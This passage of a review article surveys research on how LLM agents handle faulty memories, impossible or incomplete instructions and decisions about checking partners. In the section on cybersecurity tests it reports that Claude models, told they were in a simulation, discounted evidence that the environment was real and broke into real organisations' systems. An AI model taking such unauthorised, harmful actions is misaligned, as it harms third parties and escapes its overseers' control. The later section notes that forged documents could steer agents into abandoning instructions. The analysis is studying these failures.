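Despite the paper's title, stored lessons were better than no memory on average, but they were worse than the records the agent had drawn them from. In the last condition, the agent could write lessons for the task at hand and then discard them. Wang and colleagues give a constructed example in which an agent has to heat an egg and put it on a table. The agent looks up three failed attempts at similar tasks. In one, it tried to heat a tomato without picking it up, and in another it searched the cupboards for a microwave that was in plain view. It writes rules against these mistakes, heats the egg and deletes the rules. The rule about cupboards is useful only in this kitchen, because in another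 the microwave might be in a cupboard.

A more direct test compared agents that wrote the same kind of lessons but either kept or discarded them. Those that discarded their lessons did better in all four comparisons. The difference was largest for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, where it succeeded 55% of the time when it discarded its lessons, 27% when it kept them, and 29% when it had no memory.

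The evidence that errors lead to further errors is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as harmful if agents succeeded less often when they had retrieved it. In most settings, new lessons were more likely to be flagged if the agent had drawn them from attempts guided by a flagged lesson. But agents may have retrieved certain lessons for harder tasks, which would make both the old lessons and the new ones look harmful.

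### Instructions that do not fit the screen

In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that operate phone apps by tapping, typing and scrolling would stop when given a faulty instruction. The researchers altered ordinary instructions so that some contradicted themselves, such as "click the delete button to save the file", and others did not match the screen, such as a request to click a red button when every button was blue. The agent passed only if it stopped and reported a failure.

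| Model and conditions | Ordinary instructions | Self-contradictory | Did not match the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-5, told to check first | 76% | 51% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to check first | 67% | 59% | 42% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77% | 9% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, told to check first | 77% | 47% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, told to check first and steered | 76% | 84% | 71% |

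In some failures, the agent never questioned the instruction. For example, an agent told to click a back arrow to reply to an email might simply click the arrow. In others, the agent mentioned the contradiction in its reasoning but acted anyway. Telling the agent to check first helped many models, but several still acted on most of the impossible instructions.

The steering in the last row changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the instruction and the screen. Huang and colleagues found one direction in these activations that distinguishes stopping from acting, and others that distinguish impossible instructions from ordinary ones. While the agent chooses an action, the method applies

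new activations = old activations + m × α × v

where v is the direction towards stopping and α is the strength of the push. The switch m is 1 if the activations resemble those for an impossible instruction and 0 otherwise. The switch is essential. When Huang and colleagues left it on all the time, another model's success on ordinary instructions fell from 77% to 29%, because it kept stopping when it should have acted.

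An agent passes only if it stops. If an agent is told to "click the delete button to save the file" and clicks "save", it may do what the user wanted, but it fails just like an agent that deletes the file. A fairer test would separate harmless guesses from harmful ones. The tests mostly examined a single step. In 50 longer tasks where the conflict became apparent only after several steps, the best version stopped correctly in 36%.

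### Requests with missing details

On the software tasks in *AgentPerturb*, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any of the other 11 kinds of change. When a necessary detail was missing, the agent was supposed to ask for it, and a simulated user would then supply it.

In one of the professional tasks, the agent had to calculate how much value a company would add by buying another. Investors valued the buyer at 17.1 times its earnings, and it was paying 4.5 times earnings for a company that earned $466 million. The correct answer was therefore (17.1 − 4.5) × $466 million, or about $5,872 million. Xu and colleagues deleted the buyer's multiple, 17.1, from a plan in the earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a presentation that the agent could read. The agent didn't look for the missing number or ask for it. Instead, it multiplied 4.5 by $466 million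 and reported $2,097 million, which is the purchase price.

Xu and colleagues also read the full reasoning in 30 cases where DeepSeek-V4-Flash had completed the original task but failed an altered version. In 27, the reasoning contained no mention of a possible problem. In two it contained a passing doubt, and in one the agent identified a problem and gave up without asking the user. The most common mistake, in 13 cases, was to accept a wrong value and carry it through to the final answer.

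This sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often the agent noticed a problem and recovered. Xu and colleagues also measured whether agents succeeded rather than how often they asked questions. An agent that asked about everything could avoid some of these failures, but its user would soon tire of answering.

### When a check is worth its price

An agent that never checks will miss errors, while one that always checks wastes time and money. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested whether agents can tell when a check is worthwhile. They wrote 324 scenarios in which an agent works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row. It might delegate a job, do it another way, pay to test the partner or pay to help the partner improve. The scenarios state every relevant probability and price, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice exactly.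 It is the one with the lowest value of

expected cost now + expected cost of the best later choices

The second term is an average over the feedback that the agent might receive, so it includes the value of anything the agent learns.

In one scenario, a partner does three jobs, of types X, Y and X. The partner has a 70% chance of being skilled at each type. A skilled partner succeeds 90% of the time and an unskilled one 30%. A failure on the last job costs 12 units, and a backup that always succeeds costs 3.5. After the first job, a software update has a 40% chance of resetting the probability that the partner is skilled at X to 50%.

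| | First job succeeded | First job failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of skill at X, just after the first job | 87.5% | 25% |
| Chance of skill at X, after the update | 72.5% | 35% |
| Chance that the last job succeeds | 73.5% | 51% |
| Expected cost of delegating the last job | 3.18 | 5.88 |
| Best choice | Delegate | Backup |

The update makes the evidence from the first job partly outdated but not worthless. The result of the second job should not affect the last decision, because skill at Y is independent of skill at X.

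Chu and Huang tested each of seven models once per scenario. The table below shows how often each model made the best choice at all three stages. It also covers 74 scenarios that began with a chance to buy a test of a partner. The test was worth buying in 42 of these.

| Model | Best choice at all three stages | Needless tests bought, of 32 | Useful tests skipped, of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
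| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

Six of the seven models bought a total of 108 needless tests. In 61 cases, the result could not have improved any later decision. The other 47 tests were worth something, but less than their price. In a scenario about an archive, a test that cost 0.30 reduced later losses by only 0.046, which raised the total expected cost slightly, from 10.01 to 10.26.

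An agent can change its behaviour in the right direction and still choose badly. In one scenario, the agent could hire a partner under a standard contract, a more expensive one that rewarded good work, or one that guaranteed the result. The standard contract was best if the partner's first job passed inspection, and the contract with rewards was best if it failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the contract with rewards after a pass and the guaranteed one after a failure. Both were right to choose more protection after a failure, but they paid for too much in either case. They would have done perfectly on a test that measured only whether agents react to evidence.

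Agents can also learn about a partner from ordinary work. In a route-planning scenario, using one adviser's route initially cost 1.860 units, slightly more than the 1.837 units for reserving two advisers' routes. But using the one route showed whether that adviser was any good, which reduced the total expected cost from 9.28 to 8.68. Claude Sonnet 5 passed up this kind of opportunity in 14 of 15 scenarios. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, it always bought the information when it was labeled an audit, but never chose the work that would have revealed it.

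Poor arithmetic does not fully explain these mistakes. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities an ideal reasoner would calculate. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones.

The near-perfect score of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a model can make these decisions well when it is given the rules. At work, nobody tells an agent that a colleague is right 70% of the time or that an update has a 40% chance of making old evidence useless. The agent has to consider that something might be wrong, then estimate such figures itself. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rarely raised that possibility in the failures that Xu and colleagues examined.

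### A false assurance that nothing was real

In 2026, false guidance contributed to real break-ins during Anthropic's tests of the hacking ability of its Claude models. According to the company's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its public products.

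Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had already described how models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The September report added a fourth incident, which, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had missed in its first search of 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic found no more in a wider search of 481 million transcripts. These counts do not measure how often models misjudge such situations, because probably few of the transcripts involve a model that had reason to doubt what it had been told.

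The models saw evidence that their surroundings were real, but discounted it and carried on with their tasks. Anthropic judged this behaviour reckless and misaligned. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

The assurance was a claim about the environment, and it affected whether the task was acceptable at all, since breaking into a simulated company harms nobody. The claim was also unusually hard to disprove, because a good simulation looks real. For example, if a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation and then sees something 20 times as likely in a real system as in a simulated one, it should put the chance that the system is real at about 17%. If it assumes that the testers made the simulation very realistic, it might consider the same observation only twice as likely in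 a real system, and the chance would be about 2%.

Even a 2% chance that the company is real would be a good reason to stop and ask. If breaking into a real company does 10,000 units of harm and pausing to ask does 10, going ahead has an expected harm of 200. The model would only have to recognise that the testers might be wrong. A system that blocks the connection would be safer still, because it would not depend on the model's judgement.

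### Obeying, overriding, testing and asking

Agents built to trust their own evidence over what people tell them would also be unsafe. An agent can misread its evidence, as many did in the ARC-AGI-3 games, and if it is confident in its mistake, it may override an instruction meant to correct it. Someone can also forge the evidence. If an agent will abandon its instructions whenever a document convinces it that they are outdated, anyone who can show it a document can control it.

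An agent that always obeys will pass on every error in its instructions. If it sends customers to failing software because a colleague told it to, it does as much damage as an agent that made the mistake itself.

Besides obeying or overriding an instruction, an agent can often run a simple test, or stop and ask. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an instruction is wrong. Ignoring a correct instruction counts as a loss of 100 units, asking someone who knows the answer as a loss of 10, and running a test as a loss of 1. The test gives the right answer 95% of the time, whether or not the instruction is correct, and the agent acts on the result. The table shows the expected loss from each option, with the lowest in bold.

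| Harm from following a wrong instruction | Obey | Override | Test | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (easy to undo) | **2** | 80 | 5.1 | 10 |
| 200 (hard to undo) | 40 | 80 | **7** | 10 |
| 100,000 (permanent) | 20,000 | 80 | 1,005 | **10** |

When a mistake is easy to undo, the agent should usually follow the instruction and correct the result later. As the possible harm grows, it becomes worth running a quick test first. When the harm would be permanent, the agent should ask, because relying on a test that wrongly indicates safety one time in twenty is too risky.

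If nobody is available to ask, overriding is the least harmful option in the last row, but only because it means doing nothing. Overriding an instruction by taking drastic action can do more harm. Suppose an agent believes that new software is failing and restores an old version, permanently deleting the day's orders. If the new software was working, the agent has caused the kind of harm it was trying to prevent. An agent therefore needs much less evidence to pause than to take an irreversible step. Pausing can also be dangerous, for example if the agent is controlling a moving vehicle, so a designer may need to give it a safe way to stop.

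An agent's tests must be harmless. It can safely read a monitoring screen, but it can't safely log in to a company's computer to find out whether the company is real. The agent may also have to repeat its tests. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had five models play a grid game in which conditions could change every 25 steps. The models could spend energy to see more of the map or to reveal hidden squares. The stronger models did most of this checking at the start and very little later, although the changes could make their early discoveries outdated.

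Asking works only if the person asked knows the answer or can find it. The testers in Anthropic's incidents presumably believed that the models had no internet access. If a model had asked only "Is this a simulation?", they might well have said yes. It would have been more useful for the model to describe what it had seen and ask the testers to check the connection before it continued.
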